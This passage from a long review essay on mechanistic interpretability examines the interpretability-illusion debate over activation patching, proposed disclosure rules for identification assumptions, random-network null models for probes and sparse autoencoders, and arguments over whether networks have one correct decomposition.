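| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is what the next set of weights cancels out. When Makelov and colleagues removed it, most of the effect disappeared, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, they removed the part that the name movers can't read, and the effect barely changed.

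Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these results as facts about how a network spreads information across neurons. They also see a 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find anything, since their own successful searches reach about 85%. A patch can greatly reduce the logit difference without changing any answers. If it lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the difference falls by about half, but the model still chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this complaint, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three patches of this strength together could flip the answer.

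Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the tiny network, they removed the disconnected part of the direction for the third activation, and the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8. But they left the remaining vector at less than half its original length, while Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, so the tiny network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

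The GPT-2 results are better evidence. Wu, Geiger and colleagues largely reproduced them, with matches of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so both groups agree that the MLP direction is a poor account of how the model tracks the names. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation. They also state their own assumption that heads and MLPs are meaningful units, and acknowledge that calling the direction illusory is "much more tenuous" without it.

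The example supports Lin and Liu's general point, but they use it unfairly against Wang and colleagues. It did not overturn the 26-head circuit, which Makelov and colleagues relied on to argue that the MLP direction was misleading. A test also exposed the problem, which a sentence declaring "we assume no dormant pathways" would not have done.

### The rule applied to the Mary and John circuit

Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and similar conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

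1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the identification strategy, meaning the way the evidence is supposed to support it.
3. The main text has a numbered section of identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of the evidence that would count against it.
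5. The authors discuss how their conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

For the Mary and John circuit, Lin and Liu would have the abstract state a causal claim based on activation patching. The numbered section would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway for the task, patching does not activate parallel circuits, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. They would test the first two.

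Wang and colleagues had already tested much of this. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model disagree, and found large mismatches, so completeness failed. When they removed the name movers, dormant heads took over, so exclusivity failed too, at least for ablation. The model gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, and their metric, the logit difference, does not show how the two names compare with all the other possible words. To meet the fifth requirement honestly, they would have to state that the 26 heads account for most of the model's performance on ordinary sentences, but that other heads can replace some of them.

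Lin and Liu complain that Wang and colleagues "never engaged with" the concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised, but Makelov and colleagues' paper appeared a year later. Wang and colleagues did discuss the concern itself, using an example of two identical circuits running in parallel to explain why faithfulness is not enough. They also listed checks they had skipped for lack of time. The rule would have helped readers by putting this information in one place, but it would have added little that the paper did not already say.

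New tests are more valuable. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, who cite Lin and Liu, examined an assumption that is not on the list. Researchers often measure one head's effect and reuse the number when they describe the rest of the circuit. This assumes that the effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. To test it, Kadu and colleagues measured how much replacing a name mover's output changed the logit difference, first with an earlier head left alone and then with that head's output replaced too. If Y is the logit difference, the change in the effect is

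(Y_both − Y_earlier) − (Y_name mover − Y_neither).

Averaged over the states they tested, this was only 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect in the median run, although the largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. In a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts, the results stayed within both of their limits for a small change in all eight sentence templates. They could not complete the comparison with heads outside the circuit because most of those changes were too close to numerical noise. Their test also holds the name mover's output fixed, so it doesn't show whether the earlier head would have changed that output. Even so, readers learn which assumption they tested, how closely it held, and what the test doesn't cover.

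The five requirements don't require authors to state which explanations remain possible even if their assumptions hold. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a similar proposal for AI-assisted science, recommends that authors include this on "mechanism cards". Without it, a paper could list three true assumptions that still don't single out its mechanism.

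### The audits

Lin and Liu support the rule with two audits, which differ from Joshi and colleagues' comparison of wording and method. In the first, a single coder assessed ten papers that Lin and Liu had chosen to represent four kinds of method. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five used a validation score as causal support without a separate identification argument, and three did so partly. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were studies of how methods fail.

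No paper had the section, which is unsurprising because the field had never asked for it. The more important finding is that eight papers used a score in place of an argument, but this depends on the coder's judgement, and some of the judgements look doubtful. For example, the coder found no falsifiability test in Wang and colleagues' paper, even though it reports a completeness test that the circuit failed.

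Lin and Liu also get basic facts wrong. They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the circuit has 26 and the search covered every head in the model. They say that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied GPT-2, but the model was a one-layer transformer. They also say that Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, assumed single neurons were the right causal units. But Huang and colleagues tested other researchers' explanations of neurons, found that the explanations had "little to no causal efficacy", and asked whether neurons were the right level of analysis. These errors are a reason to recheck Lin and Liu's coding before quoting it, though they don't refute the case for disclosure.

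In the second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. They sometimes disagreed about substitution, so the count was 19 papers if Lin and Liu resolved disagreements in the authors' favour and 26 if they did not. Agreement on disclosure was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha), compared with 0.43 for substitution. When another coder reassessed the papers, the kappa against the earlier strict codes was only 0.08 for disclosure.

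Lin and Liu argue that low agreement between coders strengthens their case, because coders would easily recognise a clear statement of assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract can't contain a section of the main text, so the count of dedicated sections would have been zero whatever the papers contained. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders did not read the full texts, yet they call the absence of dedicated sections the "robust structural finding". By their own standard, the count does not identify what they claim. Only the ten-paper audit looked for assumptions in the main text.

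### Three objections

Lin and Liu say that their position does not depend on how common the problem is, and they answer three objections to the rule. Some researchers object that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, so these researchers can avoid it by describing their results in other terms. But few papers would be exempt, because Lin and Liu count "circuit" as causal language and classed none of the ten abstracts they examined as reporting only an association. An engineer who uses a circuit to decide which heads to remove also needs to know whether other heads will take over their function.

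Lin and Liu respond to the possible objection that formal disclosure is premature. They say they are only asking researchers to state what their interventions already require, not imposing a causal framework. This is a good answer where the assumptions are clear. For example, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* names conditions, such as sparsity, that can single out one steering vector where behaviour alone cannot. Assumptions are harder to state when experts disagree about what counts as a real pathway, as they did over Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction. Even then, writing the assumptions down would at least show readers where the experts disagree.

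The last objection is that the sections would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish serious assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, but they also supply templates for each method, which may make the problem worse because authors can copy them into any patching paper. The fourth requirement is the best protection, but authors can meet it by merely describing what evidence would count against an assumption, so reviewers should insist on a test whenever one is feasible. The sentence "We assume the circuit is complete" could appear in any circuit paper, but Wang and colleagues measured how badly that assumption failed in theirs, finding a mismatch of 3.09.

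## Would the same finding appear in a network that has learned nothing?

Eftekharizadeh found the weakness in the hint experiment by repeating its procedure with scrambled labels. Researchers can apply the same check to a whole network by using a null model, a comparison system they know lacks the claimed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. If a method produces the same finding in the null model, the finding is poor evidence about what the original network learned.

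*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts from this check. Maxime Méloux and colleagues published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. Its title comes from a brain-scan study.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 small volumes of the scan, called voxels, for a change in signal while a photograph was on display. Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. With that many tests, about eight should pass by chance. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold.

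*Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, points out that the study's message was only that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. People often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable. Many researchers were already making the correction. In a later journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 brain-scan studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had done so.

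Méloux and colleagues ran a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations, so this half of the demonstration closely resembles the salmon study. The probe, however, is probably detecting something real. A random network still gives each word the same starting vector every time, so traces of "awful" and "wonderful" can survive into later layers. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that BERT had learned to compute sentiment.

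### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
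- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens and used 32 dictionary elements at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 elements from each one and had Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, describe what activated them. They then gave Llama texts with some tokens marked and had it judge, from its description, whether those tokens activated the element. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

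The trained and random models had similar scores, and both were far from the control. The same was broadly true of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations. The pattern held across model sizes and when Heap and colleagues repeated some of the runs with a billion tokens.

The elements themselves were less alike. One from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant people at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. Llama can easily describe such an element, but the element only detects a word. To measure how widely each element responded, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens. An element that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but it was generally lower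 in the random models and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained models had elements that responded to many different tokens and still had an accurate description.

Heap and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from this as they revised the paper, which ICLR included in its 2026 programme. In the first version, they suggested that sparse autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In a later version, they say the result does not imply this and attribute it to averaging scores over many elements. The paper's evidence better supports the later conclusion, since entropy did separate the two kinds of model.

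Random networks may score so well partly because multiplying by a random matrix preserves sparse structure in the input. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where D holds the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same sparse z still describes the result, so an autoencoder can find it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments these sometimes made the activations look even sparser. Heap and colleagues, who ran the experiments, leave open how much of the effect comes from the input and how much from the random network.

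In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In some baselines, they fixed either the dictionary's directions or the patterns that activate its elements at random values and trained the rest. In another, they trained the directions but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more. These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few elements (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

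The result is a serious problem for the scores, although the last baseline is not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction learned from the data. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero, so a cosine of 0.6 would reflect a lot of learning.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones.

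### Four kinds of failure

Méloux and colleagues list such failures across most of the field's methods and group them into four kinds, each of which needs a different remedy.

Estimation error comes from limited data. A probe trained on 30 sentences may do well by luck, and more sentences will reveal this. Misspecification means that none of the explanations under consideration is good enough. For example, if a network stores the days of the week around a circle, a researcher who looks only for a single direction running from Monday to Sunday will miss the structure, however much data there is. To find it, the researcher has to consider other kinds of explanation.

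Non-identifiability, as with the tied circuits {A} and {B}, calls for a new kind of intervention, because more data of the same type won't distinguish the circuits. The last failure is measuring something other than what is claimed, as when a researcher offers a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses the information. Even unlimited data and a unique best probe would not fix this, so the researcher has to change the experiment or the claim.

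Méloux and colleagues trace the field's problems to a common cause, non-identifiability. Their own BERT demonstration doesn't fit that explanation very well. The correlations were chance results from testing many components, which is estimation error. The probe's accuracy is misleading only if someone takes it as a measure of what BERT has learned. The four-way division is more useful than the single cause because it tells a researcher what to fix.

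### Explanations as estimates

Their proposed framework treats an explanation as an estimate, like a poll's estimate of a party's support. Researchers first make three choices:

- μ, the questions the explanation has to answer and how much weight each one gets;
- ℰ, the set of admissible explanations;
- D, the measure of error.

An explanation e predicts an answer S_e(q) to each question q. If a(q) is the network's real answer, the explanation's average error is

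L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(a(q), S_e(q))].

The best explanation is the member of ℰ with the lowest L. If even that one has a large error, the set is misspecified. If several share the lowest error, the task is not identifiable, and Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them instead of picking one. Familiar measures are special cases:

| Measure | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
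|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with this activation? | Linear maps from activations to labels | Classification error |
| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output on this input? | Circuits, each of which answers with everything outside it ablated | Distance between the two output distributions |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | What does the network output after a swap of activations from another input? | Ways of matching a simple causal model's variables to parts of the network | 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one |

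Researchers estimate L from a limited sample but seldom report the estimate's margin of error. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the results of 85 out of 100 interchange interventions. The estimated error is 0.15, and a rough 95% interval for the accuracy runs from 78% to 92%, so a rival explanation that got 82 right would not be clearly worse. This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of interventions. Running the search again with another random seed might produce a different explanation, which is why Méloux and colleagues ask for confidence sets of explanations as well as intervals for scores.

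The framework lets researchers choose μ, ℰ and D so that their preferred explanation wins. Méloux and colleagues accept this and ask only that papers report the choices. They show that asking fewer questions doesn't produce a unique answer, because if some explanation answers every question exactly, dropping questions can only increase the number of explanations that tie with it. They also say that papers don't need the notation, as long as researchers could state the three choices if asked.

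### The test against random networks

For the comparison with null models, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B null networks, and counts how many of the null networks score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, p = 4/21, or about 0.19. The numerator and denominator each include the trained network because, if training made no difference to the score, it would be just one more random network. Each of the 21 would then have the same 1-in-21 chance of scoring highest.

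Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 100 null networks on three probing tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. The later layers had a larger lead over the random networks, so the result doesn't show that training added nothing. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the input tokens and remains after passing through random layers.

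The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia 160M. This time the null networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that, so they add something to what the embeddings contain. But because the embeddings are themselves trained, this test measures only what the later layers contributed. Measuring the contribution of training as a whole would have required a fully random network.

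The salmon study's lesson about multiple comparisons also applies to this test. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, so a researcher who tests all of them should correct for 12 comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, which gives 1/240. No layer can reach that threshold with fewer than 239 null networks. With 100, for example, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101.

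Using 20 null networks is practical for probes, but less so for methods that need heavy training. Korznikov and colleagues report that each autoencoder took about 12 hours on one GPU, so 20 null autoencoders of that size would take ten days.

### Choosing the null model

The comparison is older than the paper. Researchers were already testing probes on random networks in 2018, and Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. Méloux and colleagues extend the idea to other methods and other null models, which answer different questions:

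| Null model | What it preserves | What a finding gains by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The architecture and the input | Evidence that training contributed |
| One block of random weights | The rest of the trained network | Evidence that this block contributed |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Evidence that the probe isn't merely fitting noise |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Evidence that particular coordinates, such as single neurons, matter |
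| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Evidence that later training contributed |

A null model can test a claim only if it removes the claimed property. Rotating a network's activations is a good test of the claim that one neuron detects curves, but a poor test of the claim that some direction does, because an ordinary linear probe with correspondingly rotated weights can do exactly as well on the rotated activations.

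A null model can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, whose solutions vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across the grid destroys this smoothness, so every concept easily beat its shuffled version. The study instead compares each network with 5 untrained networks and at least 15 that had learned different equations. The network being tested has to score above the 95th percentile of their scores.

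*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tests networks trained on gene data against a series of increasingly strict null models. Its strictest threshold is the highest of the null models' 95th percentiles. The paper calls the choice of null model one of its most consequential decisions.

Even a sensible null model can reverse a result if the comparison doesn't hold circuit size fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often two defensible ways of analysing the same model lead to different conclusions about its circuits. With size held fixed, discovered circuits disagreed less often than random ones (27% against 38%, at the coarsest level of description), but across all sizes they disagreed more often (73% against 68%). Random circuits looked more stable across all sizes because any random circuit with more than 1,000 connections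 touches every component of the model, so all such circuits lead to the same conclusion.

### What null models leave open

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings of transformers, left all the other weights random, and found that the networks could still perform algorithmic tasks. A trained network might likewise rely on structure that was present before training. If so, an accurate account of how it works could fail the comparison with random networks, because the comparison tests where a structure came from, not whether the network uses it.

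Méloux and colleagues call removing dead salmons "a very low bar". They exempt from the test exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, and studies of what human users understand. The first exemption is sensible, but many interpretability papers explore and draw conclusions from the same data. A researcher who browses a dictionary for interesting elements and then reports them as discoveries still needs the test, preferably on fresh data.

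*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), an October paper on automated scientific discovery, examines what a finding establishes by passing a null control. Its first example comes from physics, where researchers often replace a complicated system with a few variables and accept the simplification if those variables predict their own future. A rule that maps every state to zero meets this criterion perfectly, since zero always follows zero. The rule passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only for numerical reasons. It failed every time on a second test, which checks whether the simplified description preserves chosen measurements of the original system.

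The next experiment concerns maps from one Pythia model's activations to another's. The criterion accepted a map if it predicted the second model's activations well, or if the two sets of activations had a similar overall geometry. It accepted 12 of 20 null maps, such as correct maps that the researchers had randomly rotated. The researchers then disturbed the first model's activations, used the map to transfer the disturbance to the second model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. This test rejected every null map and accepted the genuine one in all four settings. The original criterion was bound to fail, though, because the overall similarity of two models doesn't depend on the map, and few researchers would use that similarity to check a map.

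The experiment on sparse autoencoders is more informative. The researchers labelled each dictionary element with the next token that was most over-represented when the element was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null elements failed. The researchers then took the 150 elements with the strongest associations from each of four Pythia layers, removed each element's contribution, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They counted a label as supported if the loss rose where the labelled token came next and

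(ΔL_concept − ΔL_elsewhere) / SE > 1.96,

where each ΔL is the rise in loss and SE is the standard error of the difference. If removing an element raises the loss by 0.10 on its own token and by 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.03, the ratio is 2.67 and the label passes.

They could evaluate 405 of the 600 elements. Ablation supported 45% of the labels, compared with 0.5% for control elements that were active about as often and as strongly. The labels therefore carry causal information, but more than half failed a test of what they seem to imply.

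The test itself probably caused some of those failures. The researchers checked it with directions that ought to affect a chosen token, and it detected 90% of them in the smaller model. In the larger model, these directions often had the wrong effect, so nobody knows how sensitive the test is there. When the researchers activated elements where they are normally inactive, 65% of the labels had support, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

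The null elements were also easy to reject. They were random directions, scrambled elements, noisy copies of real elements, and elements that were almost never active. None came from an autoencoder trained on a random network, the comparison that raised doubts in Heap and colleagues' study. An element from such an autoencoder that responds only to "San" could pass the association test by predicting "Francisco", provided that the random network's activations preserve the word. Without such elements, the experiment shows that outperforming weak null models is not enough to support a label, but not how many of the unsupported labels a stricter null model would have ruled out.

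## Is there one correct way to divide a network into parts?

A stricter null model could expose more false labels in a dictionary, but it would not show whether the dictionary divides the network correctly. Many researchers assume that a correct division exists. Others think that several divisions can be equally good, and that the choice between them depends on the researcher's goal.

### Realists and pluralists

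Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, clearly state the realist view. They define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which do not break down into simpler independent factors, and compare features to the cells of an organism. On their account, researchers aim to specify a network's whole computation, possibly in as much detail as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). They want researchers to uncover the representations the network actually learned, even if these match no human concept.

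Sharkey and colleagues use similar language in their review of open problems. They describe a trained network as implementing algorithms, with different parts learning different steps, and ask how to carve it "at its joints". Neurons and attention heads are poor candidates for these parts, and some representations seem to span several layers. But the review is not consistently realist, since it leaves open whether the theory behind sparse autoencoders is true or merely useful.

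Causal abstraction defines more precisely when a simplified description is correct. Geiger and colleagues show that researchers can build such a description with three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. A weather model, for example, merges the motions of countless molecules into a single air pressure. The simplified description must respond to interventions as the detailed system does, which rules out what Geiger and colleagues call "just-so" stories. However, one network can have correct descriptions at several levels of detail, so a realist about causal abstraction need not believe in one privileged set of parts.

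Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and a part at one level is often a whole mechanism at the level below. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple activity in a brain circuit, but it also results from ion channels opening and closing. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different decompositions to suit different purposes. Purposes differ within the field, where *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes six orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions.

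The biological comparison supports only part of this view. Descriptions of organs and cells are compatible, so a realist can accept both. It is harder to defend two decompositions at the same level that contradict each other, because they can't both be true, even if both are useful.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott criticised interpretability research as reductionist. Williams and colleagues reply that researchers can dismiss the charge, because studying mechanisms does not require treating lower levels as more important or more real. This is a good defence of causal abstraction, which exists to justify higher-level descriptions, but a weaker one of Bereska and Gavves, who define features as units that cannot be broken down further. The reply also does not address the practical worry that, even if every level is equally real, researchers who start from the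 smallest parts may never reach a level at which they can predict what a large model will do.

### Larger dictionaries

The best-known difficulty for realists is feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries tend to divide one element into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found an element for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it became three separate elements for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

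Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025) examined whether any dictionary size gives the right units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (leaves nothing out) and atomic (nothing in it divides further). They compared eight sparse autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 elements, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

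The researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by inserting elements from a larger one. If reconstruction improved, the new element carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If reconstruction got worse, the combined dictionary contained the same information twice. Of the 1,536 elements in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.589 higher than elsewhere, about twice the increase for the larger dictionary.

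Larger dictionaries also combine things that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six elements describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine elements can have one for each combination, so it can describe the blue square with a single element. Training rewards describing each input with fewer elements, so it favours a "blue square" element even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

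Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It rebuilt each direction from a list of 2,304 others, using about four for each. The direction for Albert Einstein was a mixture that included science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the ingredients, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right original out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

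The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the ingredients leave much of it unexplained. A direction can also be a sum of others without the network computing it that way. "Einstein" may lie close to "scientist" because the two appear in similar texts, while GPT-2 still uses "Einstein" as a single unit. Better evidence would come from an intervention, in which a researcher tries to change blue to red in the activations and checks whether the network still treats the object as a square. If the network stores only whole combinations, there should be no separate colour to change.

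Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task. Williams and colleagues go further, suggesting that feature splitting looks like a problem only to people who assume a single true decomposition. This seems to understate the problem in the blue square example. If the network handles colour and shape separately, the dictionary with nine elements misdescribes its parts, even if it is useful.

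### One small task, thousands of explanations

Because nobody can compare a large dictionary with every possible alternative, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another checks for the first input without the second, or the second without the first.

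Méloux and colleagues tried two common research strategies. In the first, they tested parts of the network as circuits by deleting everything else, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates. An average of 536 labellings fitted each circuit, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

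Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

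Accepting explanations at more than one level does not resolve these conflicts, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations or place them in different neurons.

But some of the conflicts are milder than they appear from the totals. Imagine a neuron that adds the two inputs and so outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if a researcher separates 0 from the higher values, and AND if the researcher separates 2 from the lower values. Both labels fit perfectly, and the search would count them as rivals, but they are two rough descriptions of a neuron that adds.

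The circuit test is also lenient, because it checks only whether a circuit works on its own. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should have to give a causal justification for whatever they leave out, and they doubt that preferring the sparsest circuit would solve the problem. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they had already passed tests that intervened on the network.

### Two pathways to the same answer

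*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which nodes A and B both copy the input X, and either one can set the output to 1. A circuit can leave out either node and still work, so researchers need to justify leaving one out.

Now suppose that B reaches the output through a further node, G. If G always copies B, both pathways are active whenever X is 1. If G passes B's signal on only when A is 0, then B is a backup. Here is what each candidate explanation predicts for the output, where removing a node means setting it to 0:

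| Experiment | Only A matters | Only B matters | Both always active | B is a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, force A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, force B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, remove A and freeze G at its usual value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing each node in turn rules out the first two explanations. But no combination of changes to A and B can distinguish a backup from a pathway that is always active, because in both cases the output is 1 exactly when A or B is 1. The researcher has to record G, or freeze it at its value from the undisturbed run while removing A. If B is a backup, G was 0 in that run, so the output falls to 0.

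If B is indeed a backup, "either node is enough" and "B takes over when A fails" are both true of the network, but the second is more detailed. A researcher who wants to disable the behaviour needs only the first description, because it implies that both nodes must be removed. The second is needed to explain what produced a particular answer. Pluralists are right that the choice of description depends on the purpose, but G works the same way whichever description is chosen.

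### Maps that fit any algorithm

The parts in this example, A, B and G, are given, but in a real network researchers have to decide which patterns of activation count as a part. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on that decision. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each of the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear maps, which amount to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction.

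Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, the definition becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

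Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can use the information in a layer to compute what the algorithm would answer after an intervention, and then select activations that make the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a network receives two pairs of items and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, a small trained network fitted the expected algorithm much less well in its third layer than in earlier ones, but with non-linear maps the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network's weights were random, interventions using the most flexible maps produced the predicted answer more than 80% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

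Sutter and colleagues then tested the Mary and John task, using an algorithm with one internal variable that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but one non-linear map fitted almost perfectly from the start. The fit of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely.

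Their experiments also showed limits that the theorem doesn't cover. One algorithm for the pairs task, which starts by copying the first item, scored only about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the non-linear map was too small. On the Mary and John task, a map trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with different names.

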